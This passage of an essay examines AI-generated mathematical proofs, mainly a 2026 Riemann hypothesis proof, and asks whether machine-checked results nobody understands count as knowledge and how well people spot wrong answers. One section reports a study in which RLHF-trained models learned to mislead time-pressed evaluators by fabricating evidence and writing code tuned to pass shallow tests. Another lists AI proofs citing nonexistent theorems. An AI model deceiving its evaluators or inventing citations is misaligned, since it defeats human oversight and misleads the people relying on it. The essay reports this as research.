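The evidence from Go covers far more people. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by comparing each with what a superhuman program would have played. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after programs overtook people. Players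 also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

Players can make better moves without understanding the game better. Choi, Kang and colleagues found in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* that the improvement was greatest early in the game. They attribute this to the greater uncertainty at that stage, which makes a program's advice more valuable. But openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorise. A professional who copies a program's opening without knowing why it works will score well until the opponent does something unexpected. The new moves suggest that players did more than copy, although some of those moves may have come from programs too.

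Neither game offers much evidence that people have already reached a ceiling, since players were still improving decades after the games became professional sports. But players have not caught up with the programs, which have also improved, and a grandmaster who learns one of AlphaZero's concepts still loses to AlphaZero.

### Too hard or too many?

Even if people can understand any single result, they may not have time to understand them all. Tao divides the work of solving a mathematical problem into five stages:

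1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. Mathematicians digest and accept it, and use it in their own work.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof".

The Riemann proof completed the second stage within a day and is now at the third. AI and formal proof speed up the first two stages enormously, but Tao thinks the last two depend on people and will remain slow. He predicts "proof indigestion", in which proofs are verified faster than anyone can explain them and published faster than mathematicians can absorb them. When Tao wrote in August 2026, a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number,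 no expert had volunteered to check them, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

If each of OpenAI's 377 results took one team of experts 13 days to work through, as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did, the team would need more than 13 years. Most of the results are surely easier, but just one company announced all of them in a single day.

AI could help with the third stage too. In the First Proof project, experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and clarity. For seven of the problems, at least one of four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. But Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly. He also worries about writing that is too smooth. In a human paper, readers can often tell where the difficulty lies from an apology or an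 unusually careful lemma. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers.

How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. In a 1994 essay that Tao quotes, William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", rather than when they meet a quota of theorems. On Thurston's view, verified proofs that nobody has understood are mostly unfinished work. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, perhaps to rely on it in a computer program, can reasonably disagree.

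Carter fears that science will face the same problem in a worse form. AI systems may describe their findings in concepts that suit other AI systems, and discoveries may be "effectively stranded" in more output than any human institution can sort through. Scientists would then spend their time recovering knowledge from that output instead of creating it. Carter proposes building systems to translate findings for people, because he thinks discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be used. His own example of metformin suggests that this is too strong. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some 70 years, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. But doctors did need to know what it treats and how much to prescribe, so a discovery must be at least that intelligible.

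Ted Chiang imagined scientists in this position in his 2000 short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*. It is written as a journal editorial from a future in which enhanced "metahumans" do all the original research and share it in a form ordinary people cannot understand. Human scientists interpret poor translations and work out how metahuman inventions function. The editorial defends this work, partly because people may find uses that the metahumans overlooked. But Chiang's metahumans have little interest in explaining themselves, whereas Rubinstein could tell three AI systems to help write a guide the day after the proof came out. If AI systems can still explain their results and do so when asked, human science need not become as marginal as it is in the story.

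So far, the number of proofs looks like a more immediate limit than their difficulty. Experts were able to understand every one of these 2026 proofs that they have fully worked through, even though they had not found it themselves. But those proofs are not a random sample. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was the most important of 377 results, and its proof happened to use techniques whose inventors were available to read it. The article about it contrasts it with other recent AI proofs, which experts had not worked through. Some of those may be too hard to understand and others too obscure for anyone to bother with, and we can't tell which from the outside.

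Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand. If contributors answer honestly, their statements will show how much new mathematics no one can explain when it arrives, and how much of it people understand later.

The Riemann proof is the best single test of difficulty because it will always get plenty of attention. If many strong mathematicians with AI assistants still cannot explain the main inequality after ten years, lack of time will no longer account for their failure. Even then, the theorem might have no short explanation, like the long strings of digits that nobody can summarise, in which case an AI system would not have one either.

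Tao would judge the proof without waiting for the outcome. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has been formally verified, and he thinks such results should not be published. By this standard, the Riemann hypothesis still lacks a complete proof, although hardly anyone now doubts that it is true.

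## Does an answer that nobody understands count as knowledge?

Philosophers were arguing about this question long before the Riemann proof, because of a theorem about colouring maps. According to Appel and Haken, Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours seemed to be enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map, and he asked whether anyone could prove it. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

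Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof follows the same plan as Kempe's. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. The first part of the proof shows that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring countries from a certain list. The second part shows that if a map with one of these arrangements needs five colours, some smaller map does too. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. Kempe thought four arrangements were enough, but Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand. The work took over 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

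Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that when Haken announced the result, the audience "responded with polite applause", though one listener had expected an ovation. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, cite Appel's recollection that at a talk at Berkeley the next year, people over 40 could not believe a proof by computer was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

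### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not accept this proof without changing their idea of what a proof is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable (a person can go through all of it) and formalisable (someone could write it out in full in a formal system).
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's part in a lifetime.
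3. People accept the computer's part because they trust the machine, and that trust rests on evidence about how well computers and programs work.
4. So running the program was a kind of experiment, and accepting the proof brings experiment into mathematics.

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori if it rests partly on experience. Tymoczko accepted that people know the four-colour theorem, but claimed that it was the first theorem they knew only a posteriori, and that mathematics was now open to the kinds of error that affect experiments. Cutts (2026) makes a similar point about AI in *AI is turning math into a science*. She says mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and thinks AI is separating the two roles.

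Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" in several senses. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. The original Riemann proof is neither, because nobody could finish reading it. One person could read all of the shortened version, but that may not make it locally surveyable. A line of Lean often calls a tactic, a tool that searches for the next steps by itself, and DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, note that a tactic's output is often unintelligible. Someone could therefore read every line of the code without seeing every step of the proof.

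Tymoczko had called the four-colour proof formalisable, and Georges Gonthier showed that he was right by publishing a formal proof of the whole theorem in 2008. This gave people a much better reason to trust the result, but they still had to rely on a computer.

### Is checking a proof an experiment?

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Being able to survey a proof helps people check it, but it isn't part of what a proof is. If a student cannot follow a professor's proof, that doesn't make it a proof in some new sense of the word. Similarly, Teller thought that a worry about a computer making a mistake is an ordinary worry about whether the proof is correct.

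Teller seems right about the word "proof", but his reply leaves the question of knowledge open. A correct proof on a hard drive gives nobody any knowledge until somebody has reason to think it is correct, and if only a machine can check it, that reason includes trust in the machine. Such knowledge rests partly on experience, which need not make it less certain. In 2008 Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

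Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker also replied in 1980. They accepted that computer calculations rest partly on experience, but said the same is true of those done by hand. Anyone who does a long calculation trusts that they copied the figures correctly and did not skip a line. A careful person who averages one slip per 10,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one. The history of the four-colour theorem supports Detlefsen and Luker. Kempe's proof was wrong, even though it was short enough for anyone to survey. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken had a routine for correcting such errors, and the theorem survived.

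Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and denied that trust in a computer has to rest on experience. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his view by comparing computers with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and relies on it. She does not test her memory first or list its reliability among her paper's assumptions. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that her knowledge of the theorem is still a priori. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, an entitlement is a right to believe something, and the believer need not be able to defend or even understand that right. Burge holds that people have a similar entitlement to rely on one another's word. He extended the idea to Appel and Haken's program, which did exactly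 what they would have done by hand, only faster.

Burge did not extend it to every reliable source. He imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would be a reason to believe the genius, but the same kind of reason people have to believe a good weather forecaster. Duede and Davey place AI systems with the genius, because nobody can say what rules a trained neural network follows. They place proof checkers with Appel and Haken's program, because a checker applies the same rules as a person checking by hand. So if an AI system writes a formal proof too long for anyone to read, and a transparent checker accepts it, Duede and Davey conclude that people know the theorem a priori. By this reasoning, people know the Riemann hypothesis because the kernel accepted the proof, and would not know it if they had only Claude's word.

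The first difficulty with this view is that Burge later called part of his account of testimony a large mistake. He had held that a person could learn something from another's word on purely a priori grounds, but he came to think that such knowledge is always at least slightly empirical, because one first has to hear or read the words. The same seems to apply to someone reading a checker's verdict on a screen.

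The other difficulty is that an entitlement lasts only while people have no reason for doubt. By November 2026 anyone who followed Lean had a reason, because in July its kernel had accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They needed positive evidence that the kernel could be trusted again, and they got it from the bug's repair and the results of other checkers. That is evidence about how well certain programs work, as in the third step of Tymoczko's argument. So he seems to be right about what kind of knowledge these people have, although that knowledge is as secure as almost anything in mathematics.

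### Knowledge held on trust

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis have not run a checker either, and take the word of the people who did. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much scientific knowledge is like this, even for scientists. His main example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 years of combined work just collecting the data, which separate groups then analysed. No single author could have done the experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number. McBurnett mentions, in discussing what the Riemann proof means for mathematicians, that particle physics now produces papers with thousands of authors.

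Hardwig asked who knows the result of such an experiment. If people must have the evidence for a claim to know it, then none of the 99 authors knows what their own paper reports. Hardwig thought it absurd to conclude that the experiment produced no knowledge. He therefore had to accept either that a person can know something by having good reason to trust others who have the evidence, or that the knowledge belongs to the group and to none of its members.

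Both options allow for people who accept the Riemann hypothesis on the word of the Lean community. But trusting the physics paper means trusting physicists, because every number in it came from one who could explain and defend it. Nobody can yet do this for large parts of the Riemann argument, not even the man who released it. If a mathematician asks why one of its harder estimates holds, the final answer available is often that the kernel accepted it.

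### Processes that nobody can follow

Philosophers of science call this condition epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because a computer discards them as it goes, or may have them all but lack the time to check them.

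Opacity in this sense depends on the person. Durán and Formanek count a process as essentially opaque if ordinary human limits of time and memory stop people from following it, so the limit may be practical.

If people could be justified only by surveying every step, they would not be justified in believing most computer simulations, including weather forecasts. Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They start from a theory called reliabilism, due to Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, one good cup makes it likely that the next will be good as well, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this to computers and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

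1. Tests show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
2. Different models of the same thing agree. For example, one research team simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with a model that follows individual people and another that follows whole populations, and compared the results.
3. Similar programs have a good record.
4. Experts judge the program to be sound. Durán and Formanek consider this the weakest of the four.

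Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require that scientists who rely on a test be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. This raises the question of where the reasons stop, which Durán and Formanek admit they cannot answer.

Good results are not always enough reason to trust a method, as black hole imaging shows. Telescopes record far too little data to determine a single image, so astronomers need algorithms to fill in the rest, and some want to use neural networks. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could trust a network without understanding how it works, but only where other methods provide an independent check. They are more worried about simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, because astronomers do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail. A network trained on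 them could repeat their mistakes, and astronomers would have no second method to detect this.

Reliabilism also seems to allow knowledge where Duede and Davey deny it. They imagine a neural network that sorts maps by whether four colours are enough to colour them. It has never been wrong, and it classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable. A reliabilist can say that people would then be justified in believing the four-colour theorem. Duede and Davey say that people would have strong evidence for it but not mathematical knowledge.

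Outside mathematics this distinction would look odd, because nearly everything people know about medicine or the weather rests on evidence of this kind. But mathematicians have good reason to ask for more. The usual smooth estimate of the number of primes below x is slightly too high at every large x that anyone has checked. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is too low infinitely often, probably first near 10^316. No record of successful checks could have revealed this. A formal proof covers every case, including those nobody will ever test, so a proof checker only has to check reliably whether each step follows from earlier ones.

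### Must a proof be intelligible?

Silvia De Toffoli, a philosopher with a background in mathematics, and Eamon Duede think that a machine-checked proof still lacks something essential. They think a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas and pass them on. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they say that proofs are special because they give reasons that do not depend on testimony. Mathematicians do trust one another's results in practice, but anyone with enough training can in principle check a proof for themselves. According to the article's introduction, AI's proofs have given people no insight or understanding, so it is a profound mistake to conclude from the Riemann result that mathematics is under threat.

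That last claim is too strong for AI's proofs in general, since specialists soon understood the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for example. It is closer to true for the Riemann proof.

It is less clear that the Riemann proof fails the test about testimony. Somebody who doubts the Lean community's statement can run a checker, or even write a new one, and then has a reason to believe the theorem other than someone's word. But a reader of an ordinary proof sees why each step follows from the ones before, whereas the person who runs the checker learns that a correct proof exists and infers that the theorem is true.

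In an earlier paper, Duede and Davey say that this inference gives people a priori knowledge of the theorem. The two positions are compatible if a person can know a theorem without having what De Toffoli and Duede would call a proof of it. In that case, De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the Riemann result is not that people don't know it.

Others think a formal proof is enough. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes a definition he credits to the mathematician David Hilbert. It describes a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B", and it does not mention understanding or people. Jeremy Avigad, one of the view's best-known defenders, wrote in 2021 that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim". According to Torres, Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand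 because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, though he also said mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of it.

However, a formal proof certifies a theorem but not any particular argument for it, as Bastounis and colleagues pointed out about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest, multiply together all the whole numbers up to N, and add 1. The result is not divisible by any number from 2 to N, so it is supposed to be a larger prime. But if N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is true and Lean can prove it, but the Lean proof does not make this argument valid. Comparing a formal proof with a written one can also be hard. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent theorem, has 17 labelled results, and the Lean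 version has at least 910 separate declarations.

DeDeo and Duede also point out that confidence in formal definitions comes partly from trying them out. In an early attempt to formalise a famous theorem about primes, the definition of "prime" excluded every number, so the formal proof was valid but proved nothing about primes. People find such mistakes by testing definitions on examples, and each successful test makes a hidden mistake less likely without ruling it out. So even with a perfect checker, trusting a formal proof still involves a little of the experiment that Tymoczko saw in the four-colour proof.

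Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that correctness is not what makes proofs valuable. In their view, logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments mathematicians already accepted, so unsurprisingly, good arguments can usually be formalised. They conclude that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. The four-colour theorem supports their case, because Kempe's proof was incorrect but provided the plan that Appel and Haken used in theirs.

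### Would anything be missing if every answer were right?

One can test whether this dispute is about knowledge by supposing that nobody doubts the answers are correct and seeing which complaints remain. In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined Pythiagora, a machine that tells a mathematician whether any statement typed into it is true (described in Enayat 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). Rav thought the machine would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent methods and concepts while struggling to prove things, and with the machine they would have no reason to struggle. He assumed that the machine's answers were right and that people could rely on them.

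Weinreich (2026) takes this line of thought furthest in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, where he calls for mathematicians to reject AI altogether. He compares them with athletes, whose job is more to play well than to win. He also mentions an old trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either one win and one loss or two draws, but nobody would admire the win. Weinreich thinks people who pass on AI's proofs are likewise only messengers. This is a serious point about who deserves credit, but it doesn't make the copied moves worse or the theorems less true.

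Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026) makes the case for science in general. It begins with an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. They think people should use its answers, and they say that a world that relied on it would have knowledge. But that world would lack a lasting understanding of the world, shared among people and passed on to the next generation, which they consider an indispensable aim of science.

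One objection, suggested by Hardwig's example, is that depending on AI may be nothing new, since scientists have always depended on experts whose work they cannot follow. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when scientists rely on a human expert, at least one member of the community understands the work, and others can question that expert, disagree with them, and hold them responsible. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, the community as a whole has a gap. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but say that it cannot fill this gap.

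This answer identifies a real difference, but the difference lasts only while the result is unexplained. If an AI system can explain its proof well enough for one mathematician to master it, the community is back in the position of Hardwig's physicists. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use results that nobody understands, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century and still use lithium. Their conditions are that the scientific record marks these results as verified but not yet understood, and that researchers give priority to explaining them. They admit that researchers who spend time explaining a treatment that already works have less time to look for new ones.

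Heidari and Mohseni also give a practical reason to care about understanding, and this one does concern knowledge. An AI system that has been accurate so far may fail on a new kind of problem, and people who understand the subject are better able to notice the failure. This reason is strong in medicine or economics but weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker checks an unfamiliar argument the same way as a familiar one.

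People who accept the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof already get some of what they want from knowledge. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for any x above about 2,657, the smooth estimate of the number of primes below x is wrong by less than √x × ln x / (8π). There are about 1.1 × 10^38 primes below 10^40, far too many to count one by one. Schoenfeld's formula puts the estimate within about 3.7 × 10^20 of the true number, an error of at most a few parts in a billion billion. Anyone can now use this bound without the "if", and it will be as accurate for them as for someone who has mastered the proof. But someone who doesn't understand the proof cannot say why the primes behave this way, or adapt the proof to another problem.

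When an answer comes with a checkable proof, most of the dispute is about what mathematics and science are for. Tymoczko, Burge and Prawitz all thought that a computer proof gives knowledge, though they disagreed about what kind. Rav, Weinreich, and Heidari and Mohseni would object to a machine even if it were never wrong.

Two kinds of answer may not count as knowledge. The first is an answer supported only by the past success of the system that gave it, like the verdicts of Duede and Davey's neural network. Whether people know such an answer depends on how good the system's record is and on whether the new question resembles the old ones.

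The second is a theorem about objects that no human has a concept of. People do not need to understand why a statement is true to know it, but they do need to understand what it means. Guthrie understood the four-colour theorem in 1852, long before anyone could prove it. If nobody understood a theorem's terms, a checker could still show people that a line of symbols follows from the axioms, but they would not know the fact that those symbols express.

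## How often do people accept wrong answers as right?

To measure how well people recognise correct answers, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They can then count how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Either rate alone can mislead, because someone who rejects every answer will never accept a wrong one but will also reject every right one.

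The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on the source. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge then accepts:

| Right answers in the 100 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 75% |

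A judge who is reliable with a good source is therefore unreliable with a bad one. Mathematicians already allow for this. In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long paper claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer didn't look for an error, reasoning that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and suggested formalising the argument in Lean. Fukui did so and found that the paper hadn't proved one essential step. The reviewer's suspicion was right, but the same policy would also have turned away a correct proof.

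### Clever people outside their field

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed the test in *GPQA* so that experts would do well and other clever people would do badly. People who had or were working towards a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in their subject. Other specialists in the same subject then tried the questions, as did skilled non-experts, who could search the web but not use AI assistants. The non-experts spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. They got 34% right, compared with 65% for the specialists and 25% for guessing among the four options.

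GPQA tests recognition fairly directly, because the right answer is always one of the four options. Each mistake means accepting a wrong answer and passing over the right one. Someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 34% on average, and someone who knew about 53% would score 65%.

Some of the experts' errors were careless. Their score rises to 74% if we exclude clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to errors by the question writers, since the only evidence for many of the official answers is that specialists agree on them.

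In 2023 the best AI system in the study, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. By November 2025 Google had reported 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro model on the hardest part of the test. A non-expert who asks a current model one of these questions will usually get the right answer, but has little chance of noticing when the answer is wrong.

### Doubtful answers in an expert exam

Experts can accept wrong answers when they check one another's work quickly. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025. Specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* estimated that 29% of those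 answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence, give or take about 4 percentage points.

One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting a fraction of a second. FutureHouse cited research suggesting oganesson would be neither a gas nor chemically "noble".

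FutureHouse's figure may be too high. It relied heavily on the organisation's own AI system for searching the literature, with human experts checking a sample, and an answer that conflicts with a published paper can still be right. The exam's organisers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and put the rate of disagreement at about 18%, which is still high for an answer key.

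The way the organisers chose the questions probably increased the proportion with wrong answer keys. They kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong, and a model that correctly answered a question with a wrong key was marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter then keeps 19 good questions and all 5 bad ones, so the proportion of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. The human reviewers were supposed to catch these, but their instructions did not require them to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

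### Raters with a few minutes each

A wrong answer may also appeal to the person checking it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is training on human feedback). They trained two small language models to earn higher scores from reward models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote computer programs. Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training, with about three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Those who judged the programs had programming experience.

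The evaluators approved more answers after the training, but the models were not right more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The reading model had become better at making up or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try, but failed more thorough ones.

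Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, and the training had only rewarded approval. But the time limits matter a lot, because the passages are often around 5,000 words long and take about 20 minutes to read. An evaluator with three minutes had to rely on whatever quotations the model supplied. The experiment only tested hurried judges of small 2024 models, so it doesn't show that the same evaluators would have been fooled with an afternoon to spend on each answer.

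### Errors planted in papers

Experts miss errors even when no AI misleads them. The best evidence comes from medical journals, where several editors have sent reviewers papers with deliberate mistakes.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fake paper on a migraine drug and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 sent back reviews. Fifteen recommended accepting the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 117 recommended rejection. About two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Those who recommended rejection found only 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

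In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues describe a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer got up to three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper. Some then received training, which made only a small difference.

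These figures probably understate how many flaws the reviewers could find. Reviewing is unpaid work that people fit in around their jobs, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. But this cannot explain why some reviewers recommended acceptance.

Adding reviewers helps less than the average detection rate would suggest, because some errors are much harder to see than others. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of spotting any given error, ten reviewers together would miss only about 3% of errors. But in the *BMJ* experiment, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its authors had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, while many other errors went unnoticed by nearly everyone. If only one reviewer in twenty would notice a particular error, a panel of ten will miss it about 60% of the time.

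It is harder to measure how often reviewers reject sound work. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci described resubmitting 12 published papers, with invented authors and institutions, to the journals that had printed them a few years before. Three journals recognized the papers. The other nine papers went through review and eight were rejected, many for what reviewers called serious flaws in method. Publication doesn't prove that a paper is right, so some of those rejections may have been correct, but in those cases the original reviewers were wrong to accept the paper.

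Mathematics has no equally good experiment, but the available evidence does not suggest that its referees reliably catch errors. Fukui cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said that referees first judge whether a paper is important, and only later check whether it is correct, which they can never guarantee. Vladimir Voevodsky, a widely admired mathematician, found that a well-known paper he had written in 1989 contained a false claim. The error had survived because people do not check the hard technical arguments of an author they trust. Referees can do much better when the stakes are high. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap that took a year to repair.

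### Do people who are bad at a task also judge it badly?

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that the skills needed to produce a right answer are often the same ones needed to recognise it. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done compared with the others. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than 12% of the group but thought they had done better than 62%.

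This famous result is weaker evidence than it looks. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile, the middle of the range from 0 to 25. If every student had guessed "62nd percentile", the bottom quarter would have overestimated themselves by 50 points and the top quarter would have underestimated themselves by about 25. The pattern could therefore appear even if weak students had no special difficulty judging their work. Luck adds to the effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter on a bad day and reasonably base their guess on their usual performance.

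In *The Dunning–Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested the intelligence of 929 people, using methods that avoid these problems, and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) did find this difference in studies of grammar and logic with thousands of people, reported in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*. Weak performers seemed less able to tell which of their own answers were right.

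In another experiment, which tests recognition more directly, Kruger and Dunning asked students from the top and bottom quarters of a grammar test to mark other students' papers. The bottom quarter's marks followed the papers' true quality less closely. The objection about percentiles does not apply, because nobody was rating themselves. But only a few dozen students took part, and checking an answer in grammar takes almost the same knowledge as finding it. Somebody who doesn't know when to write "whom" cannot tell whether another person has used it correctly. Checking is easier than finding in a subject like factoring, where someone who can't factor 8,051 can still check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

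### How referees graded AI proofs

The most careful test of experts judging current AI systems is the First Proof project, which uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. Its second batch, in June 2026, produced 39 AI solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

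Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution with a mathematical error needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician's fix without checking it. The editors then combined the reports into a single verdict on each solution. They passed 17 solutions as flawless or needing only minor revisions, judged that 3 needed major revisions, and rejected 19.

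Some of the rejected solutions were easy to dismiss. A few admitted to being incomplete, and two tried to prove the opposite of the right answer. Others would have been difficult for an outsider to fault:

- One solution to a problem in geometry quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, and easily deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem.
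- A solution in probability rested on two lemmas that its cited sources do not contain. A slightly weaker version of one of them would imply a conjecture that nobody has proved.
- A solution about random processes claimed to be complete, but used a result as though it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be rare exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would find this error subtle.

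Like Tao, the referees often complained that the AI systems explained routine steps at length and rushed through the hardest ones. A non-expert can follow the routine steps and may take their accuracy as a sign that the rest is sound. A citation may likewise reassure a reader who cannot judge the step itself.

The referees usually agreed, or differed by one grade. They argued at length about one solution that relied on a supposedly published "fact". They thought the fact was probably true, but it was not in the literature and proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution. Even when the referees agreed, they may all have missed the same error, and nobody had an independent answer key for the proofs. We therefore can't calculate the two error rates from this project, but it is evidence that specialists can find serious faults in proofs that look complete.

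By October 2026 the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reported that in the third batch the best of five systems solved nine of the ten problems, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers had also started to give negative marks for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to answer. If a solution would score either 1 or −1, a system should therefore submit it only if it estimates that the solution is more likely right than wrong.

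Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Another system, MerLean, got four of the ten right. MerLean solved more, but a reader who could not check the proofs would have been safer trusting one from Siege. As the table at the start of the section shows, a source that withholds its doubtful answers makes the judge's job easier, even if the judge gets no better at it.

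### Proofs that people first thought were right

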